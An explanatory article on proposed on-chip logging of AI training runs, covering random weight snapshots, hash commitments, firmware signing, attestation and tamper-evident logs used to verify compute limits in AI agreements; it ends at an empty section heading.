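# On-chip logging of AI training: weight snapshots and commitments for later audit

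## What the logs are meant to prove

On-chip logging of AI training is a proposed way to check that companies and states keep to agreed limits on the AI models they build. Large models are produced by training runs, which are long computations on thousands of accelerators (specialised data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU). Each accelerator would, at random moments, copy the piece of the model in its memory and keep a short, tamper-resistant fingerprint of that copy. Months later, an inspector could read the fingerprints and ask the owner of the chips to account for them. The owner, called the *prover*, is the company or state that wants to show it kept the rules. The *verifier* is the government or international body that employs the inspectors and checks the prover's claim.

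The proposal addresses the difficulty of telling what a large data centre is used for. Its buildings, cooling and heavy electricity use make it hard to hide, but a company can train a medical model and a model for breaking into computer networks on the same chips with the same power supply. Only the code and data need differ. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge yields reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and in what configuration. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, let alone a permitted model from a forbidden one.

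### What a training run leaves in memory

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the network makes predictions on a small batch of data and the software measures the error. The software then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction.

The logs rely on the fact that a network's final weights depend on the training data and its order. A network with a single weight *w*, which predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, shows this. Training starts at *w* = 0.5 with the example *x* = 2, *y* = 3. The prediction is 1, which is too low by 2. The slope of the squared error is 2(*wx* − *y*)*x* = −8, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.4, to 0.9. A second example, *x* = 1, *y* = 2, moves it to 1.01. If the same two examples come in the opposite order,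 the weight ends at 0.99.

Real models have billions of weights or more, and a run can take millions of steps. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s at 80 gigabytes per chip. Training also needs memory for several other sets of numbers. Developers therefore split the model across accelerators, each of which holds one *weight shard* and updates it after every step. At intervals, they also save *checkpoints*, which are full copies of the weights and the running values that the training software needs to resume. A checkpoint is the prover's own file, while a *snapshot* is the copy that the recorder takes from a chip's memory at a moment the prover doesn't control.

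Shavit's argument for using shards as evidence rests on how improbable any particular shard is. The training settings, the random starting point and the sequence of data almost determine it. Take a shard of a million weights and keep only the plus or minus sign of each: there are still 2 to the power of a million possibilities, a number with some 300,000 digits. Nobody arrives at the same shard by accident. ("Almost", because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers make even identical runs drift apart.)

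On its own, though, a shard is nearly useless to the verifier, because it is a list of numbers from a model whose size and other parts the verifier does not know. It becomes evidence once the prover supplies a history of the training run and the verifier can test whether that history would produce those numbers.

### Hashes and commitments

No company will hand a foreign government its weights or its training data, so the scheme needs a way to commit a company to facts without disclosing them. It can use a *hash*, which is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and no one can feasibly find a second file with the same string.

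Suppose a laboratory wants to fix on Monday the order in which it will train on three files, but keep that order secret until Friday. It writes the line "news, code, law", adds a random 40-digit number, and gives the inspector a hash of the result, called the *commitment*. On Friday it opens the commitment by revealing the whole line, including the number. The inspector hashes the line, gets the same hash, and knows that the laboratory has not altered the line since Monday. If the laboratory had swapped "news" and "code" on Thursday, the hashes would differ. Three files have only six possible orders, so without the random number the inspector could hash all six on Monday and see which one matched.

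The opened commitment does not show that the laboratory trained on the files in that order, because a prover can commit to a false record. The chip's log matters because its hash is a commitment to what was physically in memory during the run, at a moment the prover did not choose.

### Which rules a log could help check

Most limits on AI development under discussion are based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Chinchilla, the Google DeepMind model in Shavit's title, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. A verifier with an authentic history of a run can do the same calculation. Regulators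 currently rely on the figures developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds no independent technical check on reported figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

Shavit names other properties that monitoring could establish. One is the kind of data used, such as whether a language model's training text included code for exploiting security holes. Another is the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for good ones. The verifier could also learn how capable the finished model is, because an authentic training history includes the full weights, on which the parties can run agreed tests. Rules can combine these properties. For example, a model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code might be forbidden to exceed a set score on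 a hacking test. A government might use such findings to enforce a ban, to require approval before training, to require safety work on the resulting model, or just to make developers report what they are doing.

The logs are meant to show whether a prover followed a rule, not whether the rule is a good one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proof that a training run stayed below some number of operations still needs a separate argument that the number tracks the danger. Shavit concedes much the same about predicting capabilities from compute.

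### Shavit's scheme and the inference behind it

A verifier wants to know that the prover did not carry out a hidden training run, but no record shows this directly. Shavit's approach requires the prover to account for so much of its chips' activity that the rest could not include a sizable hidden run.

The scheme has three parts. Accelerators log hashes of weight snapshots. The prover keeps a *training transcript* for every model it trains, which contains the code, settings, random seeds, ordered training data and checkpoints. Governments keep a register of who owns each chip, from the factory onward, so that the verifier knows which chips exist and can inspect a random sample. To protect secrets, the prover at first hands over only hashes of its transcripts. It later opens the transcripts inside a *trusted cluster*, a small, isolated set of computers that both sides accept, where programs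 check them and report the result without showing anyone the data.

A company might want to train a forbidden model on 5,000 accelerators. The chip register makes it hard to amass chips that the verifier doesn't know about. If the company uses registered chips, some of them will log snapshots during the run. It could conceal those logs or tamper with the recorder, but the verifier physically inspects a random sample of chips. If the run is large enough, the sample will very probably include at least one chip that took part, with either an incriminating hash or marks of tampering. If the verifier finds a hash, the company has to explain it. The company could offer a *spoofed transcript*, the history of some harmless run that supposedly produced the logged weights, but the verifier's tests should expose it because the harmless run would not have led to those weights. The true transcript would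 show the violation, and refusing to produce a transcript counts against the company, much as it would in a financial audit.

A single snapshot from a single chip can be enough, so the verifier does not need a complete record of the run. But the prover must also keep transcripts of its small, legal runs, because a shard of a small model, seen on its own, looks just like a shard of an enormous one.

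The conclusion also depends on every step holding. In 2023 there was no provably secure test for spoofed transcripts, and Shavit left it as an open problem. The paper's design breaks the policy goal into narrower technical problems, and Shavit accepts that the guarantees will have to be weaker if some of those problems prove unsolvable.

### The cheat who wants to look honest

How strong such a system must be depends on the adversary. Shavit assumes a *covert adversary*, a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. This could be a company that fears prosecution, or a state that values an agreement because it restrains its rivals. Shavit cites Russia as a precedent, since it let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties in return for assurance that the United States was keeping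 to the same limits.

Under this assumption, the verifier only has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, not make it impossible. If inspectors catch a given violation nine times in ten, a prover that weighs gains against penalties will attempt it only if the gain from success is more than nine times the penalty for being caught. Ansari reaches a similar standard for the hardware. Tampering should leave evidence, as with the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections, but chips need not withstand every attack.

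The covert adversary is otherwise powerful. It owns the chips and can take them apart in private. It may have a government's hackers, and Shavit allows that it might use more computing power to forge a transcript than the forbidden run used. The threat model does not cover a state that no longer cares about being caught. The logs cannot stop a government from expelling the inspectors and training whatever it likes, although the other parties can treat the expulsion as a signal and act on it.

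### Who has taken the idea up

Later proposals for international agreements have adopted parts of the scheme, but there is no consensus on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four include some form of on-chip verification and four include cryptographic proof of training. Three include both, among them Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and the report by Baker and colleagues. The count for on-chip verification overstates support for weight snapshots, because the term covers any mechanism on the chip that helps to check its activity. In the report by Baker and colleagues, on-chip verification is one of six layers, which also include external monitoring devices, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Four of the eight proposals would also prohibit training above a set amount of compute,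 with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Leaders disagreed in late 2026 about international AI rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

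No accelerator on sale keeps logs of this kind. Ansari classes proof of training, including Shavit's chip logs, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The H100 has some of the necessary features. It checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before starting, can send a signed statement of what it is running, and counts its own operations. The Chip Security Act now before the US Congress, described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), would not add the rest, because it concerns where chips are rather than what they train.

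Estimates differ on how long the missing pieces would take. Ansari cites estimates that the least mature mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wider disagreement among its experts about hardware that rival states could rely on. The optimists thought it could be in production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it could not be done at all.

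## How a chip would take a snapshot of the weights in its memory

Shavit gives the job of taking snapshots to *firmware*, the low-level software built into a chip. The accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the *host*, which feeds it programs and data. A snapshot takes six steps:

1. At a random moment the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes a processor drop its current work, and the chip freezes.
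2. The firmware reads the part of memory that holds the chip's weight shard.
3. It computes a hash of those numbers with a function that both parties have agreed on. The chip's own arithmetic units can do this cheaply.
4. The chip sends a full copy of the shard to the host, which saves it in long-term storage that the prover controls.
5. The chip keeps the hash in a small memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
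6. Training resumes. If the hash went to a server, the chip first waits for a receipt.

The freeze keeps the weights from changing during the copy. Training overwrites them at every step, so a copy made while the chip was still working could join the start of one version of the shard to the end of the next. A freeze at a random instant can still land in the middle of an update, when the chip has changed only some of the weights. Either the later comparison has to allow for such a mixed shard, or the firmware has to wait until the update is complete and rely on the prover's code to show when that is.

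Several components could read the weights from the chip's memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys them for a related design, in which a separate security processor monitors each accelerator. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, some of which can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A firmware update could make one of these processors take the snapshots, but only with Nvidia's help, because Nvidia must sign the firmware. A network card, or a device in a spare slot of the server, can also read an accelerator's memory, and a different manufacturer could supply it. However, a skilled prover might falsify what such a device reads, because the data passes through other components on the way. When the paper was written, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which shields a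 customer's data from the server's owner, also blocked outside devices from reading the memory. Memory makers are trying to build small processors into the memory itself, and these could one day take the snapshots.

### Why the moment must be unpredictable

If the prover knew when the next snapshot was due, it could swap the forbidden weights for those of a permitted model and swap them back afterwards. It would need very little notice. A shard of a billion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's link to the rest of the server at 128 gigabytes a second, so the weights could leave the chip in about a sixtieth of a second.

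Shavit therefore gives every clock cycle the same tiny chance of triggering a snapshot. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, the rate in the paper's examples, the chance in any given hour is about 0.4 per cent, however long ago the last snapshot was. If each chip instead took exactly one snapshot in every ten-day period, a prover that saw it happen on day two could train whatever it liked for the other eight days without a snapshot recording it.

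The random trigger has to come from inside the chip and stay secret until the interrupt. Shavit also considers letting a verifier's server trigger the snapshots, which could make them less frequent. But the signal would reach the chip through the prover's equipment, and the prover could hold the signal back while swapping the weights.

### Why one shard can identify a whole run

A snapshot covers one shard of a model that may be spread over thousands of chips, but it can still identify the training run. Training computes each change to a weight from an error found by passing data through the whole network, so the change depends on both the data and the weights held by other chips. After 100,000 steps, the shard has accumulated the effects of both.

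To pass off a logged shard as part of a harmless model, the prover could invent the rest of that model. But the invented layers would need a believable training history of their own, and at every step they would have to send the shard inputs and error signals that lead to the logged numbers. The prover could instead start from the true history and replace the training data. The fake data would need to have the same effect on the shard as the real data and produce what looks like sensible training, with the error falling over time. Shavit considers both approaches about as hard as forging the history of a complete model, but offers this as an intuition without a proof. The argument assumes that the shard contains more than one of the network's weight matrices, the tables of weights that make up its layers.

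It would be much easier for the prover to claim falsely that the shard contains the random starting weights of a model whose training had not begun. The verifier can rule this out only if provers must generate their starting weights by a method that the verifier can check.

### What the hash does and what the stored shard does

Suppose a shard has three weights: 0.9137, −0.2204 and 1.0482. The chip logs their hash and the prover stores the weights. Months later, inspectors repeat that part of the training and get 0.9137, −0.2204 and 1.0483. The last digit differs because chips round as they add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can vary. The two shards are nearly equal, but their hashes are unrelated, so the inspectors cannot check their result against the logged hash.

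The check also requires the original shard, which the prover brings to the trusted cluster as a stored file. The cluster hashes the file, and if the result equals the logged hash, the file is bit for bit what the chip held in memory. The cluster then measures the distance between the file and the result of the re-run, and accepts the prover's account if it is within an agreed tolerance. Without the hash, the prover could bring any file close to the re-run's result, including one it made a week before the check.

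If the prover loses the shard, it cannot make an identical one. Repeating the training gives nearly the same weights with a different hash, and nobody can recover the file from its hash. The hash is then evidence only that the chip held something at that moment. Inspectors cannot tell a failed disk from a deliberate deletion, so a rule that excused lost shards would let a cheat delete the incriminating ones. The prover would have to keep spare copies, and the verifier would have to count missing shards against the prover, perhaps with a small allowance for accidents. If training software produced identical bits on every repetition, inspectors could recreate a lost shard and hash it themselves, but Shavit expects hardware noise to prevent this.

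### Finding the weights in memory

Memory consists of numbered cells, with no labels to show the firmware which ones hold weights. Each training program determines where its weights, data and intermediate results go. In ordinary programs the weights are fairly easy to find. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, observes that common software such as PyTorch puts them in large unbroken blocks, leaves them there and reads them in a predictable order. The paper proposes obscuring that layout. A company could adopt such a defence to prevent theft and also make its weights harder for a verifier's firmware to find.

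In Shavit's main solution, the prover states which memory regions hold the weights, and the firmware logs that claim along with a copy of the compiled program, meaning the machine instructions that the chip is running. Later, the prover supplies the source code. A checker confirms that this code compiles to the logged program, then traces where the program puts its weights. Changes to PyTorch and similar libraries could make this tracing easier. If the prover named the wrong region, the snapshot contains the wrong numbers, but the checker should be able to detect the false claim from the logged program.

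The more intrusive option is to approve programs in advance. A server that the verifier trusts would examine and sign each program, and the chip would run only signed programs, much as an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. Before training began, everyone would then know where in memory the weights would be. But the prover would need a new signature whenever it changed the code that runs on its chips, which developers do often.

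Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the prover declares where the weights are stored and the system software checks the claim by inspecting the code or monitoring the program as it runs. Weights move in a characteristic pattern. Chips regularly combine their results across the cluster to update the weights, and the weights are the main data to leave the cluster when training ends. A prover could imitate or hide such patterns, for instance by encoding a forbidden model inside harmless-looking output, and Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised weights among the unsolved challenges.

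A prover could disguise the weights in a snapshot simply by splitting each weight matrix into two random-looking matrices that add up to the real one, then multiplying the data by each in turn. Neither matrix matches the real one, but the two results add up to exactly what the real matrix would have given. This roughly doubles the arithmetic in those layers, which makes it expensive in a large run. Someone who examined the logged program closely enough would also find a set of unexplained multiplications.

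### What a single chip holds

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing a model among chips, and the combination determines what a snapshot contains. For example, a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers might be trained on 1,024 accelerators. *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's matrices into slices, here eight, and puts each slice on a different chip. *Pipeline parallelism* divides the layers among groups of chips, here eight groups with ten layers each. One copy of the model then fills 64 chips, and each chip holds an eighth of ten layers, or about 1.1 billion weights. *Data parallelism* repeats this arrangement across the cluster, for a total of 16 copies, which work on different data and pool their results after each step.

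This arrangement suits snapshots well because each shard includes parts of many matrices, as Shavit's argument requires, and 16 chips hold the same shard at any time. Even a chip with a single layer would normally hold several matrices. The prover's transcript must record which slice of the weights each chip held, so that inspectors know which part of the re-run to compare with the snapshot.

Fully sharded data parallelism, a common alternative, eliminates the identical copies. Each chip permanently stores a small fraction of the weights, about 68 million if the developer uses no other parallelism method, and temporarily fetches the rest from other chips one layer at a time. A snapshot contains both the chip's own fraction and whichever layer it had fetched, and the firmware has to tell the two apart.

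In *mixture-of-experts* models, many layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers often place the experts on different chips, so the weights on a chip depend on which tokens reached its experts. Petrie and Aarne point out that a plan of the computation fixed before the run cannot describe the router's choices, because they depend on the data. Inspectors would have to recreate the routing as they repeated the training. A rounding difference could then send a token to a different expert, which would move the affected weights further from the snapshot than rounding alone would. The prover could prevent this by logging the router's choices, but the transcript would be longer.

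Many training programs multiply with weights stored in 16 bits or fewer and add the updates to a separate 32-bit copy. A snapshot of the shorter copy takes less space but is harder to match to a particular training step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values around 0.9 are about 0.004 apart, so an update of 0.0001 usually leaves the stored number unchanged, and the shards from two neighbouring steps can be almost the same. The coarse rounding still doesn't make hashes usable for comparing a re-run with the original. If the re-run rounds only one weight in a million differently, a shard of 1.1 billion weights has about 1,100 mismatches, and a single mismatch changes the hash. A snapshot of the 32-bit copy can be matched to a step more precisely, but some programs divide that copy among the data-parallel copies of the model, so part of it may be on other chips.

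### Chips that are not training a neural network

Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to log. Shavit sees no straightforward way for a chip to tell whether it is running a training job. Compilers for scientific programs could sign the code they produce, so that the firmware would recognise it as exempt. Alternatively, every chip could save snapshots of its memory and program whatever it is running, and inspectors could later identify which came from training. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a physics simulation much like a training run. The prover would save the simulation's state at intervals, and the verifier would repeat the computation between two saved states.

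Classifiers can reliably identify AI training from outside signals, such as power draw, network traffic and memory use, when nobody is trying to defeat them. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers against a prover that disguises its training as something else.

Chips that serve a finished model to users are easier to check because their weights don't change between requests. A snapshot should match the declared model exactly if both store the numbers in the same format and order, so comparing hashes would be enough.

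Shavit accepts that some chips must go without the logging firmware until someone finds a reliable way to recognise training. Exemptions could also spare universities and small research groups the overhead. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, and the verifier has to press for a larger share over time. A prover with many exempt chips could train a forbidden model on them without producing any snapshots, unless another restriction, such as limits on how those chips connect to one another, prevented large runs.

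### Other kinds of snapshot

The proposals differ in how much of the memory the chip records and in what form. The table compares five kinds of record for one chip in the 70-billion-weight example, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory and two bytes per weight.

| What the chip records | Size | What the record alone reveals | What a later match can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole memory, with a stored copy | 32 bytes, plus 80 GB held by the prover | Nothing about the contents | Everything in memory at that moment, including the weights |
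| Hash of the weight region, with a stored copy | 32 bytes, plus 2.2 GB held by the prover | Nothing about the contents | The shard at that moment, if the firmware read the right region |
| Hash only | 32 bytes | Nothing about the contents | That a file is exactly identical, as with a finished model in use |
| Random projection: sums of the weights, each weight multiplied by a random number | 22 MB, if it keeps 1 per cent as many numbers as there are weights | Some relations between the weights | That a re-run leads to nearly the same sums |
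| Statistics of the weights and their updates | A few hundred bytes | The general course of training | That the run resembles the declared kind of run |

Petrie and Aarne choose to hash the whole memory, so the firmware doesn't have to decide where the weights are. The hash binds the prover to everything in memory, and inspectors can look for the weights later. But the audit exposes far more, because the developer would hand over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. Skilled engineers might need a long time to make sure that the program hid nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could keep the logs and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or release them after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost some of their value.

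*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a choice between keeping a short hash of the weights on the chip and storing the full weights elsewhere. For training runs, the hash is of little use without the stored weights, because an honest re-run will not produce the same hash.

Unlike hashes, projections tolerate rounding differences. For example, multiplying each of the four weights 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 by a half and adding the results gives 0.6. If a re-run changes one weight by 0.0001, the sum changes by only 0.00005, so the verifier can compare sums even if the prover has lost the shard. A prover that cheats by raising the first weight by 0.2 changes the sum to 0.7, and has to lower the others by 0.2 in total to hide it. The more sums the chip keeps, the more weights the prover has to alter to hide a change. If the chip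 keeps 41 suitably random sums for a row of 4,096 weights, a change that leaves all of them the same must alter at least 42 weights in that row. But many different rows give the same 41 sums, and a prover that knows the multipliers can construct one. A projection therefore commits the prover to its weights less firmly than a hash of the full shard does, and a chip could keep both.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system on this principle to let outsiders check which data a published model trained on. At every training step, the software projects the weights, hashes the result and adds it to a chain of records. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps as a check. Hashing the projections removes their tolerance for rounding differences between the original run and a later one. The system was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.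 With the larger models spread over two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the system.

They also attacked their own system. Starting from an honestly trained model of 100 million weights, they changed its behaviour on chosen texts while trying to keep the projections the same. In some trials, they used only changes that would leave the projections the same in exact arithmetic. The check caught every altered model they report, but rounding errors probably contributed to the result in those trials. Repeating randomly chosen steps is a sounder protection against such changes.

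Statistics compress the record much further. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, each snapshot consists of 13 numbers plus one for every layer it tracks, such as the overall size of the weights and of their latest change. The system computes them from the updates that the training program actually applies, after any tampering. The verifier trains its own model to the same published plan to learn what values are normal. The two models can start from different random weights because the statistics describe the course of training rather than the exact weights it produced. For the same reason, the statistics cannot link a particular shard to a particular run. A verifier that has to train its own model would also struggle to check the largest runs.

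A fuller record could include each layer's intermediate results as well as the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns companies that adapt or run models for customers, finds it impractical to record and hash these results for every layer at every step. Its system divides the work into blocks of layers and steps, records only the values at the edges of each block and recomputes the rest during an audit.

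Nobody has published a working snapshot recorder in accelerator firmware, or measured how long a real chip would have to stop to take a snapshot. Scher and Thiergart rated on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible in 2024, estimated one to five years of development, and thought it might be worth trying on existing chips. There is a prototype of the security processor that Petrie and Aarne describe, but it measures power use and does not read memory. Liu and Sharma's system comes closest, but it runs as software on the trainer's own machines. A scrambled program protects its records, and Liu and Sharma assume that a cheat cannot imitate, extract or alter that program. That assumption may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models, but a state that owns the machines and has months to take the program apart is a much stronger opponent.

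## How the chip's record is signed, stored and protected from alteration

A company could easily type a false hash into a file. Before inspectors can treat a logged hash as evidence, they need to know which chip produced it, that the chip was running the agreed logging firmware, and that nobody has removed other entries from the log.

### A key inside the chip

A digital signature can tie a hash to a chip. It uses two related numbers, a private key and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. If the private key exists only inside one chip, a valid signature shows that the hash came from that chip. Changing even one character of the hash afterwards makes the signature invalid.

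Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. The factory burns a different secret into each chip's fuses, where nobody can rewrite it. As far as they could tell, only one security processor on the chip can read this secret. A chain of certificates, each signed with the key above it, connects the chip's public key to a root certificate from Nvidia. A verifier with its own copy of the root certificate can follow the chain down to the chip and ask an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been withdrawn.

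The verifier must also match the key to a physical chip. If the chip register lists each chip's public key beside its serial number, the verifier can trace a signed log entry to a device that an inspector can find. Scher and Thiergart warn that a basic serial number is not secure against a determined cheat. They suggest basing a chip's identity on a private key or on a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit that derives an identifier from tiny, accidental differences between chips.

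### Making sure the right firmware runs

The key is of little use if the prover can install firmware that signs invented hashes. *Secure boot* is meant to prevent this. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program built permanently into the silicon. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it. On the H100, this chain of checks passes through three processors.

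Shavit proposes that chipmakers sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics processors. But it has also signed many firmware versions without logging, and a prover could try to reinstall one. *Rollback protection* blocks this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. If version 12 introduces logging and the chip sets its minimum to 12, version 11 will no longer start, even though its signature is genuine. Scher and Thiergart report that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but doubt it is secure enough.

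*Attestation* lets the verifier check which firmware a chip is running. As the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and settings, and these hashes are called measurements. The H100's signed attestation report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. The chip derives the report's signing key partly from the firmware measurements, so different firmware produces a different key.

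An attestation report describes the chip at one moment. As Shavit points out, a prover might run old firmware for months and install the logging version just before an inspection. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the right firmware was there all along. The chip could count the clock cycles it runs without approved firmware. The verifier could demand attestations at random times and require quick answers, although this may not work at a site with no outside connection. Many chips also have an option to turn secure boot off, and a firmware update could remove that option.

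All of this relies on the company that signs the firmware. If the chipmaker secretly cooperates with the prover, it can sign firmware with a hidden way to disable logging. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the chipmaker's signing authority to the verifier. They also warn that malicious firmware might report the measurements of an honest version, in which case inspectors would have to examine the memory that holds the firmware.

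### Two places to keep the hash

The first of Shavit's two options is to keep the hash in the chip's own memory. This suits a data centre that has no connection to the outside world, perhaps because the developer fears theft of its weights. The memory must hold its contents when the power is off, but it can be small. If an entry with its signature takes 200 bytes and the chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, five years of entries fit in under 40 kilobytes. However, the prover holds the only copy, and the verifier cannot read it until it inspects the chip.

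If the chip sends the hash to the verifier's server instead, the prover, which controls the network, can block the message. But the chip stays frozen until it gets a receipt. Once the server has the hash, destroying the chip no longer destroys the evidence. The server has to sign each receipt and identify the specific message it answers. Otherwise, the prover could block new messages and answer them with old receipts.

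With 100,000 chips, the server would receive about 10,000 messages a day, from which the verifier could estimate how many chips are in operation. A greater worry for the prover is that a server failure would stop its chips one after another, and a hostile verifier could do the same by withholding receipts. Baker and colleagues address a similar problem in a scheme where chips need regular licences to keep working. They suggest that a few of the prover's own chips could grant the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The same arrangement could issue receipts.

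### How a deleted entry shows

The chip doesn't have to store the whole log itself. It can leave the signed entries on the prover's ordinary disks and keep only two things in protected memory: the number of entries so far and the hash of the latest one. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, which links them in a chain. Here is a log with three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

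| Entry | Hash of the weight snapshot | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | none | a41f |
| 2 | 90d2 | a41f | 5be8 |
| 3 | e3b7 | 5be8 | 26c9 |

The chip's protected memory holds the count, 3, and the latest hash, 26c9. Suppose the prover deletes entry 2 because the second snapshot is incriminating. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash, 5be8, but the only entry left before it is entry 1, whose hash is a41f, so the inspector can see that an entry is missing. If the prover edits entry 3 to contain a41f, the chip's signature on it becomes invalid and its hash no longer matches the 26c9 in protected memory.

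Deleting entry 3 instead leaves a valid chain of two entries. The deletion can be detected only from the chip's memory, which holds a count of 3 and a hash that matches neither remaining entry. The prover might then present a statement the chip signed earlier, when the count was 2. To rule this out, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip must include in its signed reply.

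Baker and colleagues propose such counters for a broader system in which chips sign certificates for all their work. A counter could be a set of fuses that the chip burns one by one, or other memory whose value can only increase. In their proposal, the count could also include certificates that the chip has started but not finished. For a snapshot log, the chip would raise the counter before copying the weights. If the prover cut the power during the copy, the log would have no entry for that number, and the prover would have to explain the gap.

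For chips without suitable permanent memory, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the records in ordinary memory and never turning the power off. The verifier gives the chip a password when it starts and asks for it back later. If the chip has lost power in between, it will have lost both the password and the records.

### What current chips offer

Nvidia developed most of these features for confidential computing, the mode that shields a customer's data from the server's owner. The data stays encrypted on its way to the accelerator, and the host cannot read the protected part of the accelerator's memory. The customer can ask for an attestation report before sending anything secret, and withhold the data if the report is wrong.

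A logging system has to protect against a different party, the prover, which owns the machine and writes the programs that run on it. The prover therefore has no reason to stop using the machine if its attestation report is bad. The user can also turn confidential computing off. The H100's report covers firmware and configuration but not the weights in memory.

Gu and colleagues found that commands between the host and one of the H100's control processors were encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata was not. They concluded that an attacker on the host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. If log entries used the same route, their numbering and signatures would expose such changes.

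Until recently, confidential computing on Nvidia's accelerators was mostly limited to one chip at a time. In April 2026, Ansari, drawing on earlier work, still called this the main obstacle. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported training models on eight B200 accelerators in a single server, with encrypted traffic between them. Training ran 10 to 13 per cent slower with this protection. They did not test whether it would withstand an attack.

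Nvidia now advertises confidential computing across its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. Every device in the rack needs attestation, and the abstract of an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system. A large training run may use hundreds of such racks.

All these checks start from a part of the chip called the *root of trust*. Most chipmakers keep its design secret, which is a problem if a rival state has to rely on it. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish designs that anyone can examine. Microsoft says it founded Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts Caliptra, announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025.

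The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes a root of trust, a block that chipmakers build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. The block measures the code that the chip starts with, stores the measurements and signs them with keys unique to that chip. The specification also allows firmware updates to require signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, and a treaty could use a similar rule to require signatures from both sides. A published design doesn't prove what is in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier would have to confirm that the root of trust really controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

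Neither Caliptra nor Nvidia's security processors record weights. To record them, a chipmaker would have to add firmware that takes snapshots at random moments, permission for that firmware to read the weights, and a protected counter. The verifier would also need a way to approve the firmware and confirm that it had run without interruption. Baker and colleagues prefer a small module dedicated to security, which is easier to check, and they criticise Nvidia for relying on a more general control processor. Gu and colleagues describe a separate processor on the H100 that Nvidia seems to have designed for confidential computing, but it also decrypts data, erases memory and checks commands, so it is more complex than the module Baker and colleagues want.

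### Why the owner can still cheat

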